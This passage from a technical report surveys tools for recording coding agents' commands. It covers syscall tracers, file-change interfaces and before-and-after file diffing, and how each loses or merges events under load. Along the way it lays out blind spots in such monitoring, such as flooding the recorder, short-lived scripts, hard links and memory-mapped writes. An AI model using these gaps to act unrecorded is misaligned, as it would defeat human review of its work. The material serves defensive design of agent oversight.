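The settings are the most likely cause of the difference. Sekar and colleagues tuned auditd for the best performance they could get, while Houssel and colleagues kept SPADE's defaults. The kernel holds audit records in a queue until auditd reads them. When the queue is full, the kernel can make the program wait or drop the record, depending on the settings. Settings that mostly make the program wait would produce the 2024 result, and settings that mostly drop records the 2026 result. This is an inference, because neither group ran the same workload under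 both kinds of setting.

A tracer can lose many events while slowing the build only slightly. *Ellipsis* (2022), a paper about auditing real-time systems, timed a thousand `getpid` calls under Linux Audit in each of several conditions. A call took at most just under 100 microseconds when the kernel recorded it, but no more than 20 when the kernel lost the record because its buffer was full.

Events could also be lost in SPADE, which has to interpret auditd's text records and add them to a graph. If Houssel and colleagues counted the events that reached the graph, auditd may have delivered some that SPADE was too slow to process. All four graph-building tools in their test lost most of their events in at least two workloads, while eAudit, the only tool that doesn't build a graph, lost none. But eAudit differs from the others in several ways, including its compact log format, so graph building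 may not be what caused the losses.

The machine may also have contributed. Sekar and colleagues ran auditd directly on the hardware, while Houssel and colleagues ran SPADE in a virtual machine. The 2024 study also mentions much higher losses on recent Fedora releases, which compress files by default and so write logs more slowly. If the Fedora 35 machines had that setting, it would have increased SPADE's losses.

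Part of the difference in slowdown could come from how the groups measured it. The five- and eightfold figures are based on wall-clock time, which includes any time a program spends waiting for auditd, while the 13.4% figure is based on processor time, which doesn't. But the difference in measurement can't explain the lost events.

Other work gives more reason to expect auditd to lose events. *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) classes Linux Audit among the systems that protect performance and drop events under overload. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 98% in existing tamper-evident loggers such as KennyLoggings, an extension of auditd. KennyLoggings adds cryptographic work to each record, so these measurements don't isolate auditd's own losses either.

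Comparing auditd's own log with SPADE's graph after the same run would show whether the events are lost before or after they reach that log. Someone who only wants to use auditd with an agent can do a simpler test by running `echo` 50,000 times with the intended settings, timing the run, and counting the process creations in the log. Until then, it would be unwise to assume that auditd records every event or runs fast.

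### How similar are these workloads to an agent's commands?

The kernel compile is the closest match to an agent's work because it is a real build that starts many processes and uses every core. sysdig did well on it, so it may also keep up with builds of similar C projects. A project with thousands of tiny source files may be harder to trace, because its build probably makes more system calls per second.

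Neither group tested a package installation. Postmark is probably the nearest substitute, since an install also writes and deletes many small files, and sysdig lost about 60% of its events on Postmark. The `tar` workload is a weaker match because it reads a large directory and writes a single archive, whereas an install unpacks archives into many files. A real install also pauses to download and decompress packages, which gives the collector time to catch up. An install's loss could therefore be well below 60%, but nobody has shown that it is small enough to ignore.

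Test suites vary more. Unit tests that run inside one Python process may make few system calls after loading their modules, while a suite that launches a program for every test resembles shbm. Coding agents often search with `find` or `grep`, which resembles the `find` workload, although an agent usually runs one search at a time rather than twelve.

The benchmarks are generally harsher than an agent's session. They make calls without a break, and most of the multi-core tests run identical copies of one workload. An agent's commands tend to be short, and the recorder can catch up while the model generates its next command. Houssel and colleagues' 50,000-operation workloads are less like everyday use than the compile, because each repeats one kind of action as fast as possible. However, they used the recorders' default settings, which is more realistic because few users will spend days tuning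 a recorder.

A tracer with a low average loss can still miss the event that matters. *WOOTdroid* (2026), which describes a tracer for Android, notes that a single missing `connect` breaks the chain between a suspicious download and its destination. Jiang and colleagues, who were also promoting their own tool, found that sysdig could drop up to 90% of events while one process was flooding it, and that the flood can push out the events of unrelated programs. If an agent starts a large build in the background and then runs a script that reads `.env`, the build could make the recorder miss the read.

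Loss figures also leave out events that are recorded with information missing. *Diagnosing applications' I/O behavior through system call observability* (2023) compares tracers on a run that took nearly four hours without one. `strace` added 71% to the wall-clock time and sysdig only 4%, but sysdig couldn't give a file path for 45% of the events. The paper's own tool, DIO, added 37% and lacked the path for up to 5%, because it had discarded some events. A program normally names a file only when it opens it, and later writes refer to the file by number. If a tracer misses the opening, it can record every later write without showing which file changed.

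eAudit has a smaller gap of this kind. For each program that starts, it records at most 32 command-line arguments and environment variables. Sekar and colleagues report that none of their benchmarks reached this limit, but a linker command that lists hundreds of object files would exceed it.

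## Why do tracers drop events, and what prevents it?

Tracers that lose events under load have usually observed them, but lose them on the way to the log. The part of the tracer that runs in the kernel passes events to the collector through a queue in memory, so the kernel can produce new events while the collector is still storing earlier ones.

The queue has room for a limited number of events, Q. If the kernel produces *a* events per second and the collector stores only *s*, the queue grows by *a* − *s* events per second:

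time until the queue is full = Q / (a − s)

If the queue holds 8,192 events, a build produces 60,000 per second and the collector stores 40,000 per second, the queue fills in 0.41 seconds. After that, the tracer drops one event in three.

When its queue is full, the recorder can drop events or make the traced program wait (backpressure). Its developer can also keep the queue from filling by reducing the work per event.

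### Waiting and dropping

ptrace always makes the program wait, so it doesn't need a queue.

Ordinary eBPF tools drop events. To record an event, an eBPF program must reserve space in a buffer, and according to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF ring buffer*, this succeeds only if enough space is left. Otherwise, the event is lost and the system call continues as usual.

Gregg (2023), in *eBPF Observability Tools Are Not Security Tools*, explains why developers accept dropped events. He wrote many of the well-known eBPF performance tools, which engineers run on busy production machines to find out why the machines are slow. Such a tool must add as little overhead as possible, even if its record has gaps. Gregg also recalls systems that met strict auditing rules by halting the machine if the kernel couldn't log an event. If he had designed his tools for security, he writes, he would have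 let users configure what happens when events don't fit in the buffer. For someone who reviews an agent's work, a build that takes a few seconds longer is usually a smaller problem than a deletion missing from the record, so it is often better to make the command wait than to drop the event.

Linux Audit combines the two responses. It makes the program wait for a limited time and then loses the record.

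### The backlog settings of Linux Audit

Linux Audit's queue is called the backlog, and the backlog limit sets its maximum length. In *audit_set_backlog_limit(3)*, Grubb gives a default of 64, as does a 2019 manual text in Red Hat Bugzilla, and warns that bursts of activity can overrun it. Many installations raise the limit to 8,192 in their rules file. The table shows how long backlogs of different sizes take to fill when records arrive faster than auditd stores them. The largest limit in the table, 77,000, is the highest that Jiang and colleagues could set without crashing their machines.

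| Backlog limit | 10,000 too many per second | 100,000 too many per second |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6.4 ms | 0.64 ms |
| 8,192 | 0.82 s | 82 ms |
| 77,000 | 7.7 s | 0.77 s |

The backlog also holds fewer operations than these numbers, because one operation can produce several records. Linux Audit writes separate records for a system call, its working directory and the paths involved, so a single deletion takes up several places in the backlog.

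What happens at the limit depends on the backlog wait time, a delay that gives auditd time to drain the queue (Grubb, 2014, *audit_set_backlog_wait_time*). The default is either 60,000 jiffies or 60 × HZ jiffies, where a jiffy is one tick of the kernel's timer and HZ is the number of ticks per second. A wait of 60 × HZ jiffies is always 60 seconds, but 60,000 jiffies is 60 seconds on a kernel with 1,000 ticks per second and four minutes on one with 250.

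A working auditd frees some space in the backlog in much less than a minute, so the default one-minute wait should mostly slow programs down rather than lose records, as in the tests by Sekar and colleagues. With a wait time of zero, losses begin as soon as the backlog is full. Records can also be lost because of a lack of kernel memory, errors in sending records to auditd, or a separate limit on records per second, according to the auditctl manual, which Steve (2013) quotes on the Linux Audit mailing list. A longer backlog doesn't prevent losses caused by that rate limit.

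In all these cases the record is lost, and the failure setting determines how the kernel responds. With 0 it does nothing, with the default of 1 it writes a message to the kernel log, and with 2 it panics, which halts the machine. Halting might suit a high-security server, but on a developer's laptop it could destroy unsaved work.

The kernel also counts the records it has lost, and `auditctl -s` prints this total along with the current length of the backlog. According to Grubb's *audit_reset_backlog_wait_time_actual(3)*, newer kernels keep a running total of the time system calls have spent waiting for space in the backlog, and an administrator can reset it. If the waiting time rises during a build and the loss counter doesn't, auditd is slowing the build down but the backlog hasn't lost any records.

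### Perf buffers and ring buffers

eBPF programs can pass events to the collector through two kinds of buffer. The older kind, the perf buffer, is a set of separate buffers, one for each processor core. If 16 MB is divided among eight cores, each gets 2 MB. A program that deletes thousands of files on one core can fill its 2 MB while the other 14 MB stay empty. The newer ring buffer is a single buffer that all cores share, so a burst on one core can use all of the space.

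The ring buffer can also save work. Nakryiko explains in *BPF ring buffer* that with a perf buffer, an eBPF program has to assemble the record elsewhere and then copy it into the buffer. If the buffer is full, that work is wasted. With a ring buffer, the program can reserve space first and build the record in place, but only if the record's size is fixed at compile time. File names vary in length, so Sekar and colleagues had to assemble eAudit's records elsewhere and copy them.

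Sharing has a drawback too, because the cores have to take turns reserving space. Each new entry may also require the kernel to wake the collector. According to the kernel documentation, the default timing of these wake-ups is adequate for most applications. Sekar and colleagues found that when eAudit used the ring buffer in the straightforward way, adding each system call separately, it lost up to 60% of the events on twelve cores, even though it woke the collector only once every eight entries.

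### How eAudit reduces the work per event

eAudit starts by making the records short. It uses one byte for the type of event and leaves out the thread number if a process has only one thread. Each record contains only the last three bytes of the time in nanoseconds, and a separate record supplies the rest about every 16 milliseconds. Small numbers take one byte instead of eight. On Postmark, the average record takes 17 bytes, compared with 175 for sysdig and 850 for auditd. A 16 MB buffer, the size that eAudit uses, therefore holds nearly a million of its own records but only about 96,000 of sysdig's.

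To test how much this matters, Sekar and colleagues added useless bytes to eAudit's records until they were as long as sysdig's. Wall-clock overhead rose by less than half with one or two busy cores, but it grew to about four times its original value with eight cores and eleven times with twelve. eAudit also began to drop events on twelve cores once the padding reached 128 bytes.

The second measure is to collect records in groups. Each core gathers the records of 100 system calls in its own small memory area, the message cache, so cores don't have to take turns. When the cache is full, eAudit copies its contents into the ring buffer as a single message, and it wakes the collector after every eighth message.

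The saving follows from a simple cost model. Let *p* be the number of calls per message and *w* the number of messages per wake-up. On the twelve-core machine, queuing a message took about 0.8 microseconds and waking the collector about 2.9, so

buffering cost per call = 0.8/p + 2.9/(p × w) microseconds

The last column of the table is one second divided by this cost, which gives a rough upper limit on the call rate.

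| Calls per message | Messages per wake-up | Cost per call | Calls per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.7 µs | 270,000 |
| 1 | 8 | 1.16 µs | 860,000 |
| 100 | 8 | 0.012 µs | 86 million |

Waking the collector less often can't bring the cost below the 0.8 microseconds for queuing, while larger messages reduce both the queuing and wake-up costs. This agrees with the tests, in which message size affected losses much more than the interval between wake-ups did. Putting 18 calls in each message was enough to eliminate loss on all the benchmarks that Sekar and colleagues used for this test. They chose 100 calls per message for a margin and because the collector's overhead fell by another half between 16 and 100.

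The real limit is lower than 86 million calls per second because grouping doesn't reduce the work of gathering each record and writing it to disk. The median collector time over all workloads was 48 nanoseconds per call, or about 21 million calls per second, which is not far above the 17 million that rdwr reached.

Grouping also delays events. With N cores, up to (N + w) × p events can be in memory at once, which comes to 2,000 on the twelve-core machine. To balance delay against overhead, Sekar and colleagues minimized the product of the two. If t_q is the time for queuing and t_s the time for a wake-up, *p* cancels out and the product is

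(t_q + t_s/w) × (N + w)

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives w = √(N × t_s/t_q). For twelve cores this is √(12 × 2.9/0.8), or about 6.6. The product changes little between 5 and 10, so they chose 8.

By default, eAudit sends program starts and privilege changes to the collector immediately, and it lets at most eight process creations, renames or deletions accumulate on a core. No event is supposed to stay in a message cache longer than about 16 milliseconds. A deletion therefore reaches the log soon after it happens, even on a quiet machine that would take a long time to produce 100 calls.

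### When a larger buffer helps

An easier remedy is to enlarge the queue. Sekar and colleagues found that this reduced loss in short benchmarks but not in longer ones, as expected from the formula for the filling time. Doubling the queue doubles the time it takes to fill but doesn't make the collector faster, so a long enough overload will fill a queue of any size.

Jiang and colleagues gave sysdig and LTTng 768 MB of buffer per core, the most their machines could take. Their test program produced up to 1.6 million events per second on each core. On 32 cores, sysdig still lost 86–88% of the events and LTTng lost about half. At 175 bytes per record, 768 MB would hold about 4.6 million events, which is less than three seconds of events at the peak rate, and the test lasted 30 seconds. On a single core, LTTng lost nothing and sysdig lost 19–26%. Raising the buffer from 8 MB to 768 MB also made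 the test program produce events 35% more slowly.

An agent's commands are often short enough for a larger buffer to be useful. If a package install produces 25,000 events per second for 20 seconds and the collector can store 15,000 per second, 200,000 events are waiting when the install ends. At 175 bytes each, they take up 35 MB, which most computers can spare. The collector needs another 13 seconds to catch up. A build that ran at the same rate for 20 minutes would need 2.1 GB of buffer.

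### The speed of the collector

The programming language of the collector can matter as much as the code in the kernel. For *No Two Snowflakes Are Alike*, Machado, Gião and colleagues (2025) wrote the same tracer with five eBPF libraries. It recorded the time, arguments and result of each read and write. The buffer held 256 KiB, and each event took about 156 bytes. On a six-core machine, four processes each read or wrote 32 GiB in 4 KiB blocks, which produced about 33 million events per run.

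| Library | Language of the collector | Event loss, reading | Event loss, writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| libbpf | C | 0% | 1% |
| Aya | Rust | 2% | 4% |
| BCC | Python | 53% | 5% |
| ebpf-go | Go | 63% | 6% |
| bpftrace | its own scripting language | 86% | 47% |

Reading took 78 seconds without a tracer, so events arrived at about 430,000 per second. At that rate they could fill the buffer in four milliseconds, and a collector that paused for longer lost events. Writing to the disk was slower, at about 105,000 events per second, and most collectors could nearly keep up. Machado and colleagues think the losses probably depend on how fast the collector's code processes events. eAudit's design fits this explanation. BCC's Python code loads its eBPF programs, but Sekar and colleagues wrote its buffer reader in C.

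The libbpf version recorded all the reads and lengthened the run by only about 2%. But this tracer recorded just two kinds of operation, and the researchers kept the buffer size fixed and used a single thread for each collector. Tuning the Go or Python version might reduce its losses considerably.

A second version of the tracer also copied up to 4 KiB of the data that each call read or wrote. Each event then took about 4,252 bytes, and the buffer had room for only 61 events. Every library lost more than 99% of events when reading and more than 96% when writing, and some writing runs took over 20% longer. Sending file contents through the event queue is therefore a poor way to prepare for undo. A write call also contains only a file's new content, and undo needs the old content.

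### Letting each process store its own events

Jiang and colleagues built a recorder called NoDrop, in which each thread stores its own events instead of relying on a central collector. A thread is a sequence of instructions that a process runs, possibly alongside others. Each thread has its own buffer in the kernel. When the buffer is full or the thread is about to end, the kernel pauses the thread's normal work and makes it run a small piece of code, inside the same process, that writes out the events. The thread then continues where it left off.

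The program that produces the events therefore waits, and the processor time counts against its own allotment. With Linux Audit, by contrast, all recorded programs share one backlog, so a large build can delay an unrelated command. NoDrop lost no events in any of the tests, which covered machines with 1 to 32 cores.

NoDrop added an average of 6.58% overhead to applications compared with plain Linux. 7-Zip, which mostly computes, slowed down by about 1%, the web server Nginx by 2–13%, and Postmark by 14–34%, depending on the machine and on whether another program was flooding the recorder. On a 32-core machine without such a flood, Postmark's overhead was 19% under NoDrop and 9% under sysdig. A central collector can run on an idle core while the program continues, whereas NoDrop has to interrupt the program. For a single-threaded command on a laptop with spare cores, a fast central collector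 such as eAudit's may therefore cause less delay than NoDrop.

NoDrop is harder to install than an eBPF tool because it needs its own kernel module. Its storage code also sits in the memory of the program it records, so NoDrop needs a special processor feature to protect that code from the program. Jiang and colleagues tested NoDrop on Ubuntu 18.04 but didn't test a software build, so its overhead on a compile is unknown.

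### How to tell that a record is incomplete

A log with missing events can look normal. The easiest check is to read the recorder's loss counter before and after a command. A rise means events were lost, though the counter doesn't show which ones. Linux Audit's counter covers the whole machine, so the lost events may not be the agent's. An eBPF tool has to count its own failed requests for buffer space, as the test tools by Machado and colleagues did. If a tool doesn't display this count, the absence of a warning is only weak evidence that nothing was lost.

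Sequence numbers show where events were dropped. The recorder numbers the events on each core, so if event 4,107 follows event 4,103, three are missing. The eBPF program must assign the number before it asks for space in the buffer, or a dropped event leaves no gap. If the last events of a command are dropped, no later number follows to show the gap, so the recorder needs to report the final number on each core separately when the command ends.

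Both methods detect only the losses that their designer expected. A counter in the kernel doesn't count events that the collector reads but can't write because the disk is full. A test with a known number of events, such as the `echo` test from the previous section, checks the whole path from the system call to the log. The test should start `/bin/echo` by its full path, because `echo` alone is a built-in command in most shells and doesn't create a process. It should also create and delete a known number of files, and run on all cores at once if the agent's builds do.

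A user can run the test during a real build, since results from an idle machine are a poor guide to losses under load. One way is to start a small program with a distinctive name 1,000 times at regular intervals. If 30 of the starts are missing from the log, the recorder is probably losing around 3% of process starts. If none are missing, the loss is probably below about 0.3%, assuming losses are spread evenly. But losses tend to come in bursts when the queue is full, and the test can miss a burst of a few milliseconds that falls between two starts.

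## What happens to file-change notifications when thousands of files change at once?

File-event interfaces also hold events in a queue or buffer until a program reads them, so they can overflow as tracers do. The programs that usually use them, such as file browsers and backup tools, can reread a folder if they miss a change. A record of an agent's command also needs the intermediate steps, which rereading can't recover.

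A package install is a hard test for them. As an example, suppose that an agent runs `npm install`, which creates 30,000 files in 3,000 new, nested folders under `node_modules` in ten seconds. One package also writes a script called `setup.js`, runs it and deletes it. Linux, macOS and Windows offer five main interfaces that could report this:

| Interface | Contents of an event | Process named? | Whole tree at once? | Sign of overflow |
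|---|---|---|---|---|
| inotify (Linux) | watch number, kind of change, file name | no | no | `IN_Q_OVERFLOW` event |
| fanotify (Linux) | kind of change, process ID, optional folder and file name | yes, for a privileged watcher | yes, for a privileged watcher | `FAN_Q_OVERFLOW` event |
| FSEvents (macOS) | path, event number, flags | no | yes | flags that call for a rescan |
| ReadDirectoryChangesW (Windows) | kind of change, file name | no | yes | zero bytes returned, or an error |
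| USN journal (Windows) | file and folder numbers, file name, time, reasons | no | yes, a whole volume | error when a requested record is gone |

### What an event identifies

An inotify event contains the number of the watch that triggered it, a code for the kind of change and the file's name within the watched folder. According to the Linux manual's *inotify(7)*, the event doesn't identify the user or process that caused it. If the user saves a file in an editor during the install, the event looks the same as one caused by npm. The event doesn't contain the full path either, so the watcher has to keep its own table of watch numbers and folder paths. Renaming one folder can make many of the table's entries wrong.

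fanotify does report the process ID. It was long unsuitable for recording an install, because it gained events for creating, deleting and moving files only in Linux 5.1, as the Linux manual's *fanotify(7)* explains. The option to include file names followed in 5.9, according to the Linux manual's *fanotify_init(2)*.

The watcher still has to connect the process ID to the agent's command. An install script may finish in a fraction of a second, and Linux can later give its ID to another process. The watcher can request a process file descriptor, which always refers to the same process, but the kernel creates it only when the watcher reads the event. If the process has already ended, the watcher gets an error value instead. A separate record of process starts would solve this problem.

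Originally, an FSEvents notice showed only that something in a folder had changed, as described in Apple's *Technology Overview*, last updated in 2012. From Mac OS X 10.7, according to Pike's *Module System._FSEvents*, the documentation of a programming-language library, notices can also flag individual items as created, modified or removed. These flags don't reliably show what a command did. A developer on Apple's forum found them inconsistent between `cp`, copying in the Finder and saving from an application. In *FSEvents vs Endpoint Security Framework for a macOS file-operation audit product*, Apple engineer Elliott replied that FSEvents records only changes on the disk, not how, why or by whom they were made.

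ReadDirectoryChangesW is a Windows function that returns the changes in a folder and, optionally, in everything below it. The USN journal is a log that NTFS, the usual Windows file system, keeps on disk for a volume. Microsoft's *USN_RECORD_V2 structure (winioctl.h)* lists the fields of a journal record, none of which identifies a process. The record gives the parent folder as a number, so a recorder has to look up the path. If the command has since deleted that folder, the recorder needs the folder's own earlier records to find its name.

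### Files that appear before the watch

An inotify watch on a folder doesn't extend to its subfolders. The watcher has to add a watch to each new folder, and npm doesn't wait for it to do so. Suppose that the watcher has a watch on `node_modules` when npm installs a package called `left`:

1. npm creates `node_modules/left/`, and the kernel queues an event for the new folder.
2. npm writes `left/setup.js` and `left/lib/a.js`. Because `left/` has no watch yet, the kernel produces no event for either file or for the folder `lib/`.
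3. npm runs `setup.js` and deletes it, again without an event.
4. The watcher reads the event from step 1 and adds a watch to `left/`.
5. npm writes `left/index.js`, and the kernel queues events for it.

The watcher now has events for `left/` and `index.js` but none for `lib/`, so it never adds a watch to `lib/` and misses everything npm writes there later.

The Linux manual recommends scanning a new folder immediately after adding a watch to it, and adding watches to any subfolders found. If the watcher scanned first, it would miss any file created between the scan and the watch. If it adds the watch first, it may find the same file twice, but duplicates are easy to remove.

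In the example, the scan finds `lib/` and `a.js`, so the list of files is complete again. It doesn't find `setup.js`, which no longer exists, and it shows only the current content of `a.js`, not whether `setup.js` rewrote the file after npm had unpacked it. A malicious package could use such a short-lived script, so a reviewer needs a record of the script and its changes more than the list of files that the scan restores.

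Moving a folder into the watched tree can hide even more changes. If an installer unpacks a package in a temporary folder outside the tree and then moves that folder in, inotify reports only the folder's arrival, not the files inside it.

The other interfaces can avoid this race. fanotify has the same problem if the watcher marks folders one by one, but the Linux manual describes monitoring a whole file system as race-free. FSEvents and ReadDirectoryChangesW can watch a whole folder tree, and the USN journal covers the whole volume. But with such a wide watch, events from unrelated programs also fill the queue.

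With inotify, the 3,000 new folders also need 3,000 watches. Linux limits the number of watches per user, and Watchexec's *Linux inotify limits*, written for users of a file-watching tool, notes that all of the user's applications share this allowance. An editor watching the same project uses up part of it.

### When the queue is full

The `max_queued_events` setting limits the length of an inotify queue. When the queue is full, the kernel drops events but always adds an `IN_Q_OVERFLOW` event. This event has the watch number −1, so it doesn't show which folder's events are missing, and it doesn't include a count of them. fanotify behaves the same way. Its limit was fixed at 16,384 events before Linux 5.13 and is now adjustable, and a privileged watcher can remove it.

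Creating and writing a small file triggers at least four inotify events (create, open, modify and close). If every folder already had a watch, the example install would produce 120,000 events for its files, or 12,000 per second. If the watcher can process 8,000 per second and the queue holds 16,384, the queue fills after 4.1 seconds and the kernel then drops about 23,600 events, a fifth of the total. If the watcher requests only file creations and closings after a write, the rate falls to 6,000 per second, which it can handle. It then still records every file, but not the individual writes.

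fanotify can also apply backpressure. With its permission events, the kernel holds a program's request to open a file until the watcher allows it, which gives the watcher time to copy the old content for undo. But there are permission events only for opening, reading and executing. `rm notes.txt` can delete the file without waiting for the watcher, so this method doesn't protect against the most obvious kind of damage. The watcher also needs a second fanotify queue for creations and deletions, because Linux doesn't allow both kinds of event in one.

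ReadDirectoryChangesW loses more in an overflow than the Linux interfaces do. Windows allocates a fixed-size buffer at the first call. According to Microsoft's *ReadDirectoryChangesW function (winbase.h)*, an overflow discards everything in the buffer. The function then either returns success with a length of zero bytes or fails with the error `ERROR_NOTIFY_ENUM_DIR`. In both cases, the program has to list the folder again.

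Over a network, the buffer can't exceed 64 KB, but a program can choose a larger one for a local folder. An entry takes 12 bytes plus two for each character of the file's path, so 64 KB holds about 500 entries with 60-character paths. If each new file produces two entries, the install fills a 64 KB buffer in roughly 80 milliseconds. Microsoft (2011) explains on a developer blog that the function is meant to save directory viewers from constantly relisting a folder. For that purpose, an occasional full listing works well after an overflow.

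Apple's *Using the File System Events API* describes two levels of warning in FSEvents. The flag `MustScanSubDirs` means that the system has combined events from a folder and its subfolders, so the recorder has to rescan everything below the path in the notice. The flags `KernelDropped` and `UserDropped` mean that communication failed between the kernel and the background program that distributes the events, so the recorder has to rescan every folder it monitors. FSEvents also keeps a database of past events, so a recorder that crashed can request the events it missed, but the database can't supply events that never reached it.

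The USN journal handles a burst best because its records are on disk, so a slow reader can catch up after the install. Microsoft's *Creating, Modifying, and Deleting a Change Journal* says that NTFS deletes old records at regular checkpoints once the journal exceeds a set maximum size plus a margin. A reader that requests a deleted record gets an error, according to Microsoft's *READ_USN_JOURNAL_DATA_V0 structure (winioctl.h)*. Each record takes 60 bytes plus two for each character of the file name, or about 100 bytes for a 20-character name. At three records per new file, the install would add about 9 MB, well below a maximum of, say, 32 MB.

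### Merged events

All this assumes one event per change, but the interfaces often combine several changes into one event, even when the queue is far from full.

inotify merges an event with the one before it if the two are identical and the watcher hasn't read the earlier one yet. A hundred writes to a log file may therefore appear as one event or as many, depending on how fast the watcher reads. The Linux manual warns that a program can't use inotify to count file events reliably. The order of different events survives, so a creation still comes before a deletion.

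fanotify can merge consecutive events of different kinds if they concern the same file and the same process. The result is a single event with several flags. An event with the flags for "modified" and "closed after writing" doesn't show whether the process wrote once or opened the file again for a second write.

FSEvents merges changes over a period that the watching program sets, which is three seconds in Apple's sample code. In an example from O'Reilly's *Watching Directories*, a user adds one file to a folder, modifies another and deletes a third, and the program gets one notice that the folder changed. Flags for individual items recover only some of the lost detail. If a file has both the "created" and "removed" flags and still exists, the command may have replaced an older file, whose content is now gone, or created a new file, deleted it and created it again.

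The USN journal collects reasons from the time a program opens a file until it closes it. Microsoft's *Change Journal Records* gives the example of a user who writes to a file, sets its time stamp, writes again, truncates it, writes a third time and closes it. These six operations produce four records, because the second and third writes add no new reason. The records show that the user wrote to the file before truncating it, but not that the user wrote to it again afterwards.

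Merging events does little harm when the goal is to list changed files. It matters more when a command changes a file temporarily. A script could alter a configuration file, start a program that reads it, and then restore the original text. A merged event shows that the file changed, and comparing its content before and after the command shows no difference, but neither reveals what the program read.

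### Losses with and without a warning

After a reported overflow, a recorder can mark its record as incomplete and rescan the files. To detect deletions, it needs to compare the scan with an earlier list of files. Scanning only for recently modified files could miss many of those added by a package install, because `tar` normally restores the modification times stored in an archive, which can be years old. In *Magic Folder on Linux*, davidsarah suggested this kind of scan for Tahoe-LAFS, a file-storage system with a synchronisation feature, in case an inotify queue overflowed. The project eventually closed the ticket as "wontfix".

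A loss can also go unnoticed because software misses or mishandles the warning. A Windows program that checks only whether ReadDirectoryChangesW succeeded will overlook the zero length. According to a bug report, Chokidar, a file-watching library, mishandles the `MustScanSubDirs` flag and reports a deletion instead. One commenter worked around this by ignoring events with that flag, because notifications for the individual files seemed to follow. That may be acceptable for restarting a development server, but a recorder that did the same would discard its only sign of a gap.

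A warning doesn't prove that events are missing, either. The developer on Apple's forum often received `MustScanSubDirs` for external drives where nothing had changed along the path. FSEvents doesn't report how many events were lost. Apple's Endpoint Security framework, which reports individual operations to security software, numbers its messages, and gaps in the numbers show how many events of each type the kernel dropped, according to documentation quoted by Elliott.

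Other losses come without warning, and a larger queue doesn't prevent them. One is the inotify race described above. inotify also doesn't report a change to a file in a watched folder if a program makes the change through a hard link (another name for the same file) outside that folder. Some package managers, such as pnpm, can hard-link project files to a central store, so a command that alters the store can change the project without an event. With fanotify, a watcher that marks one mount misses changes made through another mount of the same files, though marking the whole file system avoids this. Neither Linux interface reports writes through memory mapping, in which a program changes a file by changing its own memory. When the program closes the file, a watcher can still learn that it was open for writing.

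On Windows, a notification can also arrive late. ReadDirectoryChangesW detects a new file size or write time only when the data reaches the disk, which may happen after the command has finished. A recorder that stops listening when the command ends could miss those changes.

### Missing measurements

The Linux manual and the Apple and Microsoft documents give limits and warnings, but no measured overhead or loss rates. The two comparisons of complete recorders discussed earlier, by Sekar and colleagues and by Houssel and colleagues, didn't include a file-event interface. The loss figures for the example install are therefore calculated, not measured. Elliott guesses that programs on a Mac normally make between 100 and 1,000 `open` calls per second, and that a hostile process could easily exceed 10,000. The example install creates 3,000 files per second, so it would be well above the range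 he considers normal.

The known-count test suggested earlier for tracers would also work for a file watcher, with unpacking an archive of files in deeply nested folders as the workload. The tester would have to switch off rescanning and count the files that have a creation event, because rescanning could make the final list perfect even if the watcher had missed most of the events.

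## What does comparing files before and after a command show, and what does it cost?

A recorder that has lost file events can rescan the folder to see how the files ended up. State diffing relies only on comparing the files before and after a command. To capture the starting state, the recorder either lists every path with some evidence of its content or has the filesystem preserve the current version. If commands run one after another, the end state of one can serve as the starting state of the next, so the recorder only has to examine the files once more for each command.

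Several tools for coding agents compare files before and after a command. *SABER* (2026), a safety benchmark, extracts state changes from agents' shell commands. Wu and colleagues compare the workspace before and after each command, but use `strace` to record reads and processes.

### Four ways to find the differences

The simplest recorder scans the directory tree and compares names, sizes and timestamps with an earlier list. It doesn't open the files, but it has to look up every one, even if the command changed nothing.

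A more thorough recorder also hashes each file, which requires reading every byte in the tree. A hash is a short fingerprint that practically always differs if the content does. Git combines the two methods by keeping a list of sizes and timestamps and normally rereading only the files for which these have changed.

An overlay filesystem avoids the need to search every file for changes. It presents two folders as one: a lower layer with the original files and an upper layer that starts empty. When a program first writes to an original file, the overlay copies the file into the upper layer and changes the copy. New files also go there, and a marker in the upper layer hides each deleted file. The recorder only has to list the upper layer, but it should still compare each file there with its original, because changing only a file's permissions can also put it there.

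Copy-on-write filesystems such as ZFS and Btrfs never overwrite data that a snapshot still uses. They write the new version elsewhere and update the pointers that lead to it, up to the root of the filesystem's tree. A snapshot keeps the old root. To compare two snapshots, the filesystem follows both trees and skips every branch they share.

| Method | Work grows with | Old content available? |
|---|---|---|
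| Names, sizes, timestamps | number of files in the tree | no |
| Hashes | number of files and their total size | no |
| Upper layer of an overlay | changes since the layer was last empty | yes, in the lower layer |
| Two snapshots | changes between the snapshots | yes, in the earlier snapshot |

An overlay does some of its work while the command runs. If a program adds one line to a 2 GB log file, an ordinary overlay first copies the whole file. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026), a sandbox for agents, avoids this with reflink, a filesystem feature that lets two files share data until one of them changes. An edit then copies only the 4 KB blocks it changes.

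Reading files can also become slower. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) describes BranchFS, an overlay that runs as an ordinary program outside the kernel. BranchFS read a 50 MB file at 1,655 MB per second, compared with 8,800 MB per second for the normal filesystem. A mode that bypasses the program for unmodified files raised the speed to 7,236 MB per second.

### A project with a large dependency folder

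Suppose a JavaScript project has 2,000 files of its own and the 30,000 files in `node_modules` from the earlier example. At an average of 20 KB each, the 32,000 files take up 640 MB. The agent runs a test command that changes ten files, or 200 KB.

These estimates assume that the files are still in memory, that looking up a file takes 10 microseconds and opening it another 20, and that hashing runs at 500 MB per second. Scanning 32,000 files then takes 32,000 × 10 µs = 0.32 seconds, and hashing their 640 MB of contents takes 32,000 × 30 µs + 640/500 s = 2.24 seconds, including the time to look up and open each file. Listing and hashing an overlay's upper layer, with 10 files totaling 0.2 MB, takes 10 × 30 µs + 0.2/500 s, or about 0.7 milliseconds.

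| Method | After the test command | After 200 such commands, in total | After `npm install` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | 0.32 s | 64 s | 0.32 s |
| Hashes | 2.24 s | 7.5 min | 2.24 s |
| Upper layer | 0.0007 s | 0.14 s | 2.1 s |

The overlay loses most of its advantage after the install, because nearly the whole tree is new. The figures for later commands assume the recorder empties the upper layer or starts a new one each time. Otherwise it has to go through the 30,000 installed files again after every command.

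A change of 200 KB is a high estimate. Dong and colleagues found that agents repairing code changed about 0.005% of the file data in an average step, which would be 32 KB in this project. In a typical run, 77% of the checkpoints followed steps that only read files. After such a step, an overlay's upper layer is empty, but a scan still takes the full 0.32 seconds.

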